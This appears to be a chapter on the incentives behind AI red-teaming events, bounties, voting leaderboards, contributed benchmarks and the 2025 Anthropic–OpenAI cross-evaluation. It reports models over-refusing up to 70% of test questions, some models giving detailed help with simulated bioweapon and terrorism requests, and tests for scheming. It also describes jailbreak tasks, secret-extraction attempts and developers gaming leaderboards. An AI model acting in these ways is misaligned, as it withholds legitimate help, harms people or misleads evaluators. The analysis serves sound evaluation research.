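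Quorum has several safeguards to answer the objection that a credit rewards careless reviews as much as careful ones. Reviewers have to score five criteria and write at least 150 words of comments. After the decision, authors rate how helpful each review was. A top rating raises the reviewer's reputation by three points and a poor one lowers it by five. Editors can also cancel the credit for a bad review and take away 20 reputation points.

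None of this requires anyone to check whether the reviewer read the paper. A careless reviewer can write 150 words in a few minutes. At NeurIPS, authors rated favourable reviews more highly, so Quorum's reviewers may learn from author ratings to be kind. The journal doesn't assign papers a handling editor, and its editors step in only for problems such as spam and ethical breaches, so few people could notice a plausible but empty review. Random audits would address this more directly, but would use up some of the reviewing time that credits are meant to supply. A prize for a confirmed flaw avoids part of the problem, because it rewards what the reviewer found by checking the paper.

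## Public red-teaming events and flaw bounties

A flaw bounty is a payment for finding a failure in a system. Because the payment depends on results, nobody has to check how hard the finder looked, but someone has to decide whether the failure is real and matters. At a public red-teaming event, a few adjudicators judge the failures that many participants report, and the developers then decide what to change.

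Participants are easy to find. About 2,500 people queued before the doors opened at one event. Adjudicators are scarcer because they need to know the rules, the model and often the subject of the finding. Participants seldom review each other's findings, and if they did, they would be judging rivals for the same prizes, like the artists in the exhibition game.

### DEF CON 2023

In August 2023, AI Village, a community of machine-learning and security specialists, held a public event with two non-profits at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. According to the organisers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people took part and eight developers supplied models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Participants had 50 minutes and could choose from 21 tasks, such as getting a model to do a sum wrongly, invent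 a law or reveal a hidden credit card number. They needed only one successful conversation to complete a task.

Participants submitted 6,384 conversations and graders accepted 2,702, according to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*. That is 42.3%, but the slides give the rate as 45.39%. They don't explain the difference, though their figure would be correct if about 430 submissions were never graded.

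ITPro Today reported that graders accepted 76% of submissions showing faulty arithmetic, 61% of those with invented geography and 45% of those with false legal information. Arithmetic may have had the highest rate because the models were worst at it, but a wrong sum is also the easiest of the three errors to confirm.

The organisers didn't publish the time per decision, but it can be roughly estimated. If grading ran ten hours a day for the two and a half days, a new submission arrived every 14 seconds on average. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, which draws on a New York Times report, reports seven judges. If they did all the grading, each had about 100 seconds per submission. That is long enough to check a sum, but not to read a long conversation and compare its legal claims with a reliable source.

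A rehearsal at Howard University the month before had shown how much labour grading takes. In AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, an organiser recalls that the graders kept up when there was about one for every five players. DEF CON had about 200 laptops, so the same ratio would have required about 40 graders. The rehearsal also showed that one person could sort the submissions, but final grades needed more than one grader. The organiser lacked the cultural background to grade several of the submissions.

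Many participants also repeated each other's work. Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) reports that they tried one well-known trick 580 times without success.

### Why one bad answer was not enough

For the 2024 event, AI Village asked participants to show that a model failed more often than its developer said it did. AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* explains that a developer can dismiss any single bad answer as a fluke, since nobody expects a model to be right every time.

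Participants tested OLMo, an openly published language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a separate model meant to block harmful requests and answers. They received a *model card*, which describes what a model is for and how well it performs. One of its claims was that the system would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups.

Suppose the true refusal rate is exactly 95% and Maria asks 20 such questions. She has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of getting at least one bad answer, so one bad answer doesn't contradict the card. Five or more would be evidence against it, because that would happen in only about 1 in 400 such tests if the card were right.

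Statistical evidence can mislead too. If 400 people each ran Maria's test on a different topic, one would probably get five bad answers by chance and could report them in good faith. A less honest participant could run many tests and report only the worst. The event's software made this harder by recording every prompt and answer. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024), who helped run the event, report in *To Err is AI* that spot checks of these records exposed several submissions whose arguments didn't match their data. These audits of participants' work took far less work than repeating the tests.

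Even a sound statistic doesn't show whether a flaw matters. Colin Shea-Blymyer, who won the prize for the best single report, asked whether a developer should update a model's card if the model refuses only 90% of toxic questions about left-handed people.

### DEF CON 2024

The 2024 event drew 495 participants, who submitted 200 reports. A panel from the Allen Institute and its partner, the UL Research Institutes, played the role of the vendor and judged the reports. According to AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*, the panel's basic rule was to pay a bounty whenever a report led it to change the model's documentation. Participants could appeal to the organisers, who had independent experts available.

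The panel had far more time for each report than the 2023 graders did. If we again assume ten-hour days, the panel as a whole had to judge one report every six minutes to get through 200 in two days. But each report was an argument backed by data, and McGregor and colleagues compare judging one to a small peer review. The judges worked nonstop through the weekend to read every report by hand, according to CSET (2024), a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

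To save time, the panel reviewed in stages and read a report in full only if it passed some quick checks. Most reports went back to their authors at the first stage, usually because they showed one example of a known kind of failure instead of a pattern.

This frustrated participants who were used to reporting software bugs, where one working example is enough. During the first day, the panel therefore introduced a $50 prize for an interesting single example and a $500 prize for evidence of a systematic failure. The smaller prize kept people participating, but it rewarded them for mass-producing *jailbreaks*, ways around a model's safeguards. At $50 each, 200 jailbreaks would have used up the $10,000 fund. By the end of the day, the panel had stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks and required evidence of a general failure.

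Dustin Farley, who was new to testing AI, describes the effect of these changes in AI Village's *Generative Red Team 2 Review*. The panel returned his first report and asked which part of the model card it contradicted and by how much. He submitted six reports on the first day, then stayed up until 3 a.m. running 20 prompts 25 times each. The panel asked for more data on that report too, and paid him $500 after further revisions. He earned $2,350 in all, including a $1,000 prize for his body of work. His last open report failed because he had left out the statistics and the event ended before he could add them.

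Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, had a similar experience. He writes on CSET's blog that when he had eight prompts showing that OLMo gave false legal information, the panel told him he was close to a large bounty but needed 20, so he wrote 12 more. AI Village published an account by another participant, who earned a first bounty after adding the numbers the panel asked for.

These accounts come from people who won money, and those who gave up after one rejection may remember the event differently. Still, the accounts suggest that returning reports with specific advice improved them. The panel therefore had to read some reports several times, and McGregor and colleagues say they were in effect running a help desk.

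On the second day, the panel stopped taking reports in languages other than English because it had trouble grading them. It also had to decide what counts as harm, which can depend on why the user is asking and on local law and custom. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*. They argue that red-teamers partly define harms through their choice of prompts, categories and measures, rather than discovering a fixed set. Two careful adjudicators could therefore disagree about a finding even if they agreed on what the model had said.

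McGregor and colleagues put the total payout at $7,400. DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*, a review of the convention's research, reports that $7,850 was shared among 48 people, about one in ten participants.

### Paying for new failures

If an event pays the same for every failure, participants have good reason to repeat whatever already works. Organisers could instead pay more for failures unlike those already found. *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2025) reports two randomized experiments on this idea, each with more than 500 recruits.

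The participants, paid online workers in the United States, tried to make a small language model produce harassing replies. Software scored each reply from 0 to 1 for harassment. It also scored how far the reply's meaning was from that of the most similar earlier one. The control group saw only the harassment score, h, and earned a bonus proportional to it. The other group also saw the novelty score, n, and earned a bonus proportional to

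h × n

In the first experiment, in April 2025, the novelty multiplier n ranged from 0 to 1, so the novelty group could earn at most as much as the control group for the same reply. In the second, in July, it ranged from 1 to 2, so the novelty group earned at least as much. For a reply with a harassment score of 0.8 that was 30% of the way up the novelty scale, the control group earned 80% of the full bonus, while the novelty group earned 24% in April and 104% in July.

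Rehse and colleagues measured efficiency by adding up h × n and comparing the total with the bonuses paid. Paying for novelty was more efficient in April and less efficient in July. But the novelty group received less money for a given reply in April and more in July, so identical replies from both groups would have produced the same pattern. The result is therefore little evidence of how people searched. Rehse and colleagues acknowledge that the design partly explains the April result.

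The average scores are more informative, and they were disappointing. The main comparison used the reply with the highest h × n in each chat, and the novelty group scored lower in both experiments (p = 0.025 and p = 0.037). Its best replies were less harassing and only slightly more novel, and the difference in novelty could be due to chance. The two groups sent similar numbers of messages, which suggests the novelty group was trying about as hard but had a harder task.

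The incentive made the novelty group's messages more varied, although the model's replies as a whole were not consistently so. Among replies above a minimum level of harassment, the novelty group's were significantly more novel in both experiments. Organisers might therefore do better to set a minimum level of harm and pay for novelty only above it. Rehse and colleagues also suggest having participants explore new topics before looking for failures within them.

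The paper is a draft that still lacks some tables, and its participants were not experienced red-teamers, who might manage both goals at once. Participants saw a single novelty score, which showed whether a reply resembled an earlier one but not which subjects nobody had tried. McGregor and colleagues propose publishing successful reports during an event, which would give participants that information and reduce duplicates, but would also give them reports to copy.

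### Competitions with automated judges

Human graders can't keep up with the largest recent competitions. In March and April 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute ran a month-long contest in which participants attacked 22 models. Many of the models were *agents*, which can take actions such as using software tools. Gray Swan (2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million attempts to get the models to break 44 specific rules, and that 62,000 of those attempts succeeded. The contest paid $171,800 to 161 of its thousands of participants.

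| | DEF CON 2023 | DEF CON 2024 | Gray Swan 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 8 | 1, with a filter | 22 |
| What counted | One bad conversation | Evidence against the model card | One broken rule |
| Volume | 6,384 submissions | 200 reports | 1.8 million attempts |
| Accepted | 2,702 | 48 people paid | 62,000 |
| First judge | Human graders | The developer's panel | Software |

The 3.4% success rate in the Gray Swan contest is not comparable with the 42% acceptance rate from 2023, because the Gray Swan rate counts every attempt, while the 2023 rate covers only the conversations participants chose to submit.

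Most of the 62,000 successes must have repeated an earlier break of the same rule on the same model, since 22 models and 44 rules give only 968 combinations, or an average of 64 successes each. The five leaders all finished with 924 different breaks, so they had probably broken all 44 rules on 21 of the 22 models. Repeats still have some value if people used different methods, and they show how easy a failure is to reproduce. The contest also rewarded novelty more simply than Rehse and colleagues did, with prizes for the first break of a particular rule on a particular model.

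Automated judging makes this volume possible, but at this volume even a small error rate matters. If the software had judged every attempt and wrongly accepted 1% of the failed ones, it would have produced about 17,000 false successes, more than a quarter of the total. Gray Swan's summary doesn't give an error rate. The UK institute helped calibrate the software, and people there reviewed participants' appeals by hand.

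Appeals correct only wrongful rejections. A participant will complain if the software rejects a valid finding, but nobody will complain if it accepts an invalid one, except perhaps a rival who could see it. An adjudicator who fears only appeals is therefore safest accepting doubtful findings, whereas a careless journal reviewer may be safer rejecting doubtful papers. Organisers would have to audit a random sample of accepted findings to catch lax acceptance. None of their accounts reports such an audit, so lax acceptance is hard to rule out.

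Another safeguard is to use several judges. GSMA's *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, a set of contest rules from the mobile industry's trade body, requires two of three judges to approve a submission. If each judge independently accepts 20% of invalid findings, the panel will accept about 10%. This halves the errors but takes two or three times as much reading, and it reduces errors much less if the judges share a misunderstanding. The same rules impose no penalty for failed attempts beyond a possible tie-break, so participants lose little by submitting doubtful findings and leaving the judges to check them.

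McGregor and colleagues would rather filter by reputation, as commercial bug-bounty sites do. The three winners of the 2023 event had 58 of their 72 submissions accepted, or 81%, about twice the overall rate. That comparison makes filtering look more effective than it is, because people won by having submissions accepted. A strict filter could also have kept out people like Farley, the top earner of 2024, who had little experience with AI.

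### Security theatre

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) asks in its subtitle whether red-teaming is security theatre, a measure that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. DEF CON's own almanack titles its chapter on the 2024 event "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit" and argues that a collection of great hacks hasn't made AI systems secure.

Sven Cattell, who leads AI Village, argues in that chapter that nobody can properly red-team a model in public while its documentation is too vague about what the model should do. He would prefer permanent programmes for reporting flaws, like those software companies have, where people could also challenge the developers' own tests.

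The organisers' own assessment of their first event supports the critics. AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3* says that the 2023 format "did not lead to the discovery of unknown flaws". It says that the 2024 event did find new failures, but that developers had trouble using either event's findings at scale.

Defenders reply that outsiders try things employees wouldn't think of. Michael Sellitto, a policy official at Anthropic, told CyberScoop at the 2023 event that "you just can't do internally" what thousands of people from different backgrounds can do. Anthropic had supplied a model and benefited from the association, but the argument is plausible. At Singapore's 2026 red-teaming challenge, participants needed 58 techniques and more than an hour to get protected information out of a model in English. In Khmer, the model revealed it in response to the first simple question, according to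 the country's digital regulator (IMDA, 2026). This is one comparison, but a developer whose testers all work in English would probably miss such a failure, as would an event that accepts only reports in English.

Shea-Blymyer's winning report shows how hard it is to tell whether outsiders found something new. The model card didn't mention legal advice, and the panel changed it after seeing his evidence. But another Allen Institute document, which participants hadn't received, already disclaimed that use, so the card's authors knew of the risk.

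In a fairer test, the developer would give a third party a list of the flaws it already knew about before an event. The organisers could then count how many accepted findings were missing from the list. They could also have a team of employees test the same model for the same number of hours, and compare the two sets of findings.

For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people involved in red-teaming and observed three public events. They conclude that the events help educate people about how AI models fail, but that the public can test only systems that companies have already built and has little say in their design. An event could educate people well even if it never found a new flaw. The charge of security theatre applies when a developer or government cites the event as evidence that a model is safe.

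### What developers do with the findings

The public can't easily tell what became of the failures accepted in 2023. The developers took part on condition that the models stayed anonymous and that disclosure came about six months later. Fortune (2023) reported that fixes would take time and millions of dollars. The organisers' full report came out the following spring. Its summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), says that the published conversations don't identify the developer, and that some developers supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied complete systems with extra safeguards. An outsider who finds a failure in the data can't ask the model's developer about it or check whether it ever affected a product.

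A summary of the Gray Swan results came out sooner, about five weeks after the contest, but seven of the 22 models stayed anonymous at their developers' request. The sponsoring companies received the full set of attacks, which they can use to test later models. The summary doesn't describe what the companies changed. Withholding working attacks is reasonable while people could still misuse them, but a developer could publish how many accepted findings it has fixed without revealing how the attacks worked.

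The Allen Institute was more open about its response, partly because a report earned a bounty only if it led to a change in the documentation. The institute's model card now warns users not to rely on OLMo for professional advice. After one of Farley's reports, the panel added that certain changes to a prompt could reduce the refusal rate for malicious requests from 90% to between 66% and 72%. These additions help people who read the card, but they don't change the model itself. McGregor and colleagues expect later versions to benefit from the reports.

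By judging the reports, the panel found one fault it could fix directly. WildGuard was supposed to block harmful requests, but the organisers had connected it so that it only instructed OLMo to refuse them, and OLMo didn't always do so. Many of the reported failures therefore depended partly on the event's set-up, and participants had no way of knowing this.

The best-documented weakness of these events is that graders are overloaded. The evidence is their workload in 2023, the rule changes and the English-only rule of 2024, and the move to automated judges. Before the 2024 event, AI Village predicted that statistical reports would take longer to review and increase the backlog. It pointed out that the US National Vulnerability Database, which catalogues software flaws, already couldn't keep up with the reports it received. There is also reason to suspect that developers left accepted findings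 unused in 2023, but the models were anonymous, so no one can check.

At the 2024 event, the organisers also found that faulty tests behind the model card could give false assurance. They had assumed that the tests measured OLMo's performance reliably. For a third event, AI Village planned to pay participants for finding errors and gaps in the tests.

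## Volunteer votes and contributor-written benchmarks

Public red-teaming events struggle because someone has to judge every finding. Voting sites avoid this by asking people only which of two answers they prefer. A preference can't be false the way a report can, so the site just counts it, but a vote doesn't show whether the voter read the answers.

### How votes become a ranking

The best-known voting site began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Its operators later renamed it LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. A visitor types a question, and two unnamed AI models answer it side by side. The visitor chooses one answer, a tie or "both are bad", and only then learns which models answered.

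Counting each model's wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives every competitor a score. If models A and B have scores R_A and R_B, A's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model that is 100 points ahead should win 64% of the time. Software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. A tie counts as half a win for each model.

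Ratings can compare two models even if no visitor has compared them directly. If A is 100 points ahead of B, and B is 100 points ahead of C, A should beat C 76% of the time. This assumes that one scale describes everyone's preferences. If A writes better poems and C writes better code, the result depends on what visitors ask.

### Careless and dishonest votes

An Arena voter has almost nothing to lose, so F is close to zero in the inequality b + aF > c. Reading two long answers may take several minutes, while clicking takes a second, so whether people read depends on how much they care about the answers. Hiding the models' names until after the vote gives people a reason to vote, much as hidden reviews did at Airbnb, but a random vote also reveals the names.

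Nobody knows how many people vote carelessly. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) estimated the effect of careless voting by taking 55,000 real votes on 64 models, replacing some with random votes and recalculating the ranking. With 10% random votes, one of the three models they followed rose from 39th to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed at 21st.

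Purely random votes don't favour any model in the long run. They pull every win rate towards 50%, so a model that should win 64% of the time wins 62.6%, but the order stays the same. The five-place moves must therefore be mostly chance, among models with similar scores, and should shrink as the site adds to the roughly two million votes it had collected by October 2024. Carelessness that follows a pattern is more harmful. If hurried voters tend to pick the longer answer, more votes won't correct the error.

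Careless votes are also hard to detect, because careful people disagree. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science students unlimited time to rate answers to open-ended questions on five criteria. The students' agreement ranged from slightly worse than chance to about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement. A site that discarded votes against the majority would discard many careful ones. The researchers suggest comparing each person's overall ranking of the models with everyone else's, or asking voters for written reasons. The comparison works only for people who vote often, and asking for reasons would probably leave the site with many fewer votes.

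Dishonest votes do more damage than random ones because they all favour the same model. Zhao and colleagues tested this on three models, giving 10% of the votes to one model at a time, and each rose by at least four places. Arena limits how many votes can come from one internet address each day, tries to block automated visitors and looks for unusual voting patterns. In October 2024, the researchers still got automated votes past these defences, casting only ties to avoid favouring any model. That test is two years old, so it is weak evidence about the site's current defences.

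First place can depend on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that removing 0.003% of the votes, or about two in a set of 55,000, could change which model came first. They searched for the most influential votes, so losing two at random would rarely matter, but the result shows that the leaders were practically tied. Rankings from MT-bench, which used expert judges and carefully written questions, were notably more robust.

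### The dispute over private testing

Developers can improve their leaderboard position without casting votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies tested several unreleased versions of a model on Arena and published only the score of the version they released. The researchers found 27 such versions tested between January and March 2025 by Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten by Google. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the same leaderboard.

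Choosing the highest of many scores rewards luck as well as quality. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and each score has a standard error of ten points. The highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. With 27 versions, it will be about 20 points too high.

Singh and colleagues tried this by submitting two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* attributes the difference to ordinary noise, since the two scores' margins of error overlapped. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can choose between two noisy scores will publish the higher one.

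The operators' better argument is that the advantage from luck should disappear as new votes arrive. They put it at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. If Arena pools old and new votes, another 3,000 should roughly halve it. An 11-point lead is small, equivalent to winning 51.6% of the time, but it can move a model up several places where scores are close. The advantage is also largest at release, when a new model gets the most attention.

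Versions that differ in quality offer a larger advantage, though its size is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the simulated gain at about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen how much the simulated versions varied, which determines the result. It also argued that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

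Whether that is a good thing depends on what the chosen version is better at, since a model can please voters more without being more accurate or useful. For Llama 4, Meta entered a version it had customised to appeal to human voters. The operators said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer, and they changed their policies.

Companies can also train on the questions visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When the researchers experimentally increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little improvement on other tasks. LMArena replied that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show how people would vote. ArenaHard's rankings have closely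 matched Arena's, but that match may not hold for a model trained to do well on this kind of question.

LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would also label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived. Its plans included neither of the critics' main proposals, which were to publish the score of every version tested and to limit how many a company could test at a time, perhaps to three. The operators say any developer may test as many versions as the site can handle. But this policy helps a company with 27 versions to test much more than a university with one, and Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic labs.

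Arena has since published its ranking software, and in February 2026 it announced a programme to fund independent research on AI evaluation. Outsiders can use the software to check how the rankings are calculated, but not whether voters read the answers. Arena is now a company with $150 million of new investment, so research it doesn't fund remains important.

### Voters became harder to please

Voters' standards can change even when the models stay the same. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models whose versions stayed fixed. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for all 14 pairs of models that voters often compared in both years, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

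Repeat voters also became harsher, as far as the researchers could follow them by internet address, so new voters don't fully explain the rise. The rise also persisted after the researchers controlled for question type and difficulty. The most likely explanation is that better models raised people's expectations.

Voters' preferences between models changed much less. In 2024, the stronger model in each pair kept winning about the same share of the votes that picked a winner. If many more people had begun voting at random, that share should have moved towards 50%.

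However, this test isn't very sensitive. Over seven and a half months, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way. If an extra 10% of votes were random, a 64% share would fall by only 1.4 points, which could easily go unnoticed. The result also doesn't show how careless voters were at the start.

Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift by comparing each model's monthly results with those of other unchanged models. This reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 percentage points a month to 0.19. The unchanged models work somewhat like seeded flaws, because they give organisers a fixed reference for measuring the judges.

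### How a question entered Humanity's Last Exam

A benchmark's official answers can be wrong, so someone has to check them. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI created a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions from outside contributors. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe how they selected the questions.

The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone whose question they accepted could become a co-author of the paper. Contributors submitted each question with its answer and an explanation. Several leading AI models then tried to answer it, and the question went forward only if they failed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this filter.

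People with graduate degrees in relevant fields then reviewed the questions. Each question received one to three reviews in the first round, and organisers and reviewers made the final selection in the second. Reviewers didn't have to fully verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

The time limit is understandable. Reviewing 13,000 questions takes about 1,100 hours at five minutes each, but 13,000 hours, or more than six years of full-time work, at an hour each. But many of the questions were too hard for anyone to check in five minutes, so a reviewer could follow the rules and approve a clear and interesting question without ever finding out whether its answer was right.

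Contributors didn't have to review each other's questions. Requiring them to do so could have provided more reviewing time, but they would have been judging their rivals for the same 550 prizes. It would also have helped only if the organisers could match each question with someone who knew the subject.

### Why the filter collects wrong answers

A model can fail a question because the question is hard or because the official answer is wrong. A filter that keeps the questions models fail therefore keeps both hard questions and questions with wrong answers.

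Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which (5%) have wrong official answers, and a filter removes the questions where the models' answers match the official ones. The models answer 90% of the 950 sound questions correctly, so 95 of those remain. They match the wrong official answer on only 10% of the faulty questions, so 45 of those 50 remain. Of the 140 questions left, 32% are faulty.

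The problem gets worse as models improve:

| Sound questions the models answer correctly | Sound questions kept | Faulty questions kept | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 45 | 9% |
| 90% | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 99% | about 10 | 45 | 83% |

This effect could have been large in Humanity's Last Exam. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer, and 90% of those got past the models, they would make up 3,150 of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers, or 24%. The 5% is only an assumption, and some attempts were probably new versions of the same question. But this rough calculation shows why reviewers need to be more suspicious of questions after such a filter than before it.

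The filter also favours honest mistakes over good questions. If Ines writes an easy question and gives the right answer, the models will probably solve it and she will win nothing. If she gets the answer wrong, the same question looks difficult enough to deserve a prize.

### What the audits found

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit that develops AI for scientific research, reported that about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that were wrong or misleading according to published research. The audit combined human review with AI analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

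The organisers already knew that the exam contained errors. Soon after its release, they had started a bug bounty for mistakes that made a question invalid. Scale AI said that typos didn't count and that duplicate reports would be rewarded first-come, first-served. Like red-teaming prizes, the bounty paid people for what they found, so it couldn't ensure that anyone had checked a particular question.

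After the FutureHouse audit, the organisers had experts recheck questions in biology, chemistry and health. Phan and colleagues report that the experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, compared with 15.4% for the exam as a whole. The organisers also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep updating.

The 18% and 29% figures are not directly comparable because they cover slightly different subjects. An expert who disagrees with an official answer may also be wrong, and reviewers can differ over whether an answer that is true only under certain conditions is misleading. Still, both figures are high enough to affect model scores. If 18% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score only about 82%.

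The most thorough check, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered all 2,500 questions. The team used outside experts and AI models, and its own experts made the final decisions. They approved 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and classified the other 689 as uncertain. The researchers work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among those the exam ranks, so they have an interest in the results.

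These numbers don't mean that almost three-quarters of the official answers were wrong. Some repairs changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. Many uncertain questions were in subjects such as engineering and the humanities, where the experts couldn't determine whether the official answer was right.

The models' scores allow a better estimate of how many questions were repaired. On questions whose wording or answer the researchers had repaired, seven models gained between 30 and 40 percentage points. On the whole exam, excluding questions with images, they gained about 8 to 11 points. For five of the seven, the overall gain was about 26% of the gain on the repaired questions. Since only repaired questions could have changed the score much, they must have made up about a quarter of the questions tested. This is fairly close to what FutureHouse found in two subjects,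 although not every repair corrected a wrong answer.

One of the faulty questions shows how an easy question could survive. It was about a technique in which one AI model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model should accept the draft if both models are the same. The official answer was less than 100% of the time, because of tiny differences in how computer chips do the calculation. Zhai and colleagues corrected it to exactly 100%, which follows directly from the method's formula.

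If the filter kept many questions like this, the repaired questions should be easier than the others. All seven models scored 1 to 14 points higher on the repaired questions than on the corrected exam as a whole. This fits the selection effect, but bias in the new answers could also explain it. The researchers used AI models to help find suspicious questions and suggest repairs, which may have biased the new answers towards those that models tend to give. Human experts made the final decisions, which should reduce this bias but may not remove it.

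### Fuller review and public review

A benchmark can use the same kind of filter and still have fewer errors if reviewers check the answers thoroughly afterwards. In the example with 140 surviving questions, if quick reviewers catch 20% of the 45 faulty ones, the faulty share falls from 32% to 27%. If thorough reviewers catch 80%, it falls to 9%.

*FrontierScience* (2026), a set of expert science questions from OpenAI, describes a more demanding process. An independent expert read each question, answer and explanation. The organisers discarded any question on which the expert and the writer couldn't agree, which makes it easier for reviewers to raise doubts. Open-ended research questions received at least two independent reviews, and experts in each field made a final check of the whole set. Writers and reviewers could still make the same mistake.

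The process also removed some questions that OpenAI's models had answered correctly. The paper acknowledges that this probably makes the benchmark harder for those models than for others. Filtering questions can therefore distort comparisons between developers even when every official answer is right.

BIG-bench is a collection of more than 200 tasks published in 2022 by Google researchers and hundreds of other contributors. They proposed tasks as code changes on GitHub, where reviewers discussed them. As with Fedora's package reviews, anyone could later see what a reviewer had asked and how the contributor had responded. But a single task could contain hundreds of questions, so even a detailed discussion of its design didn't show that someone had checked every answer.

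Public review also makes a benchmark easier to contaminate, because developers train models on text from the internet. OpenAI reported in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data. *FrontierScience* keeps some of its questions private to help detect this problem, but outsiders can't audit those questions.

Some community projects collect existing benchmarks instead of writing new ones. Inspect Evals, which the UK AI Security Institute runs with partner organisations, accepts contributors' code for running published benchmarks, and maintainers review it on GitHub. Contributors don't have to review others' code in return. Checking whether the new code reproduces the original paper's scores can reveal programming mistakes, but code that matches those scores perfectly will also reproduce any errors in the official answers.

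## AI developers and public institutes testing each other's models

When two AI companies test each other's models, each knows whose work it is judging, can embarrass the other, and expects to keep dealing with the other for years. This is the closest AI evaluation comes to a direct exchange like Maria and Tom's. Voters on Arena, by contrast, don't know whose model they are judging, and the developer can't repay them for their vote.

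### The 2025 exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on models the other had already released. OpenAI (2025) explains that both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models because these would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI ran its tests through Anthropic's public API, which customers' software uses to send requests to a model.

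OpenAI tested whether the models obeyed an operator's instructions when a user contradicted them, resisted jailbreaks, avoided inventing facts, and avoided scheming (deceiving people in pursuit of a goal). In one test, the operator's instructions contained a password and simulated users tried to extract it. Both Claude models kept it secret every time, as did OpenAI's o3. A jailbreak test used 60 forbidden questions in about 20 versions each, or roughly 1,200 attempts per model.

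Anthropic relied more on long simulated conversations. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, agents built on Claude generated thousands of them, and researchers wrote more scenarios by hand. An AI investigator also ran 50 open-ended investigations of each model, with about 100 turns per investigation.

| | OpenAI's tests of Anthropic's models | Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models |
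|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini |
| Main criticism | Refused up to 70% of questions in tests for invented facts | All but o3 gave detailed help with simulated requests about drugs, bioweapons and terrorism |
| Main praise | Best at putting the operator's instructions before the user's | o3 better aligned than Claude Opus 4 on most measures |
| Stated weakness of the tests | Automated grader made more mistakes about Claude | Claude models did much of the scoring |

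Both companies said their tests were artificial and the comparisons weren't entirely fair. OpenAI's staff had found some of their test conversations by attacking OpenAI's own models, which probably made those models look worse than Claude. Anthropic's set-up didn't follow OpenAI's advice on using its API, which may have handicapped OpenAI's reasoning models. A test can therefore unintentionally favour one side.

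OpenAI and Anthropic published their results at the same time, which resembles Airbnb's remedy of hiding reviews until both sides have finished. But OpenAI's report includes a response to Anthropic's findings, so OpenAI must have seen them before publication. It could have adjusted its own report in return, though nothing shows that it did.

OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 a few weeks earlier, and it answered several of Anthropic's criticisms by pointing to GPT-5's improvements. Criticism harms a company less when the company is already replacing the models being criticized, so Anthropic had less reason to fear retaliation than if it had tested GPT-5 before release.

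### Why there has been no second round

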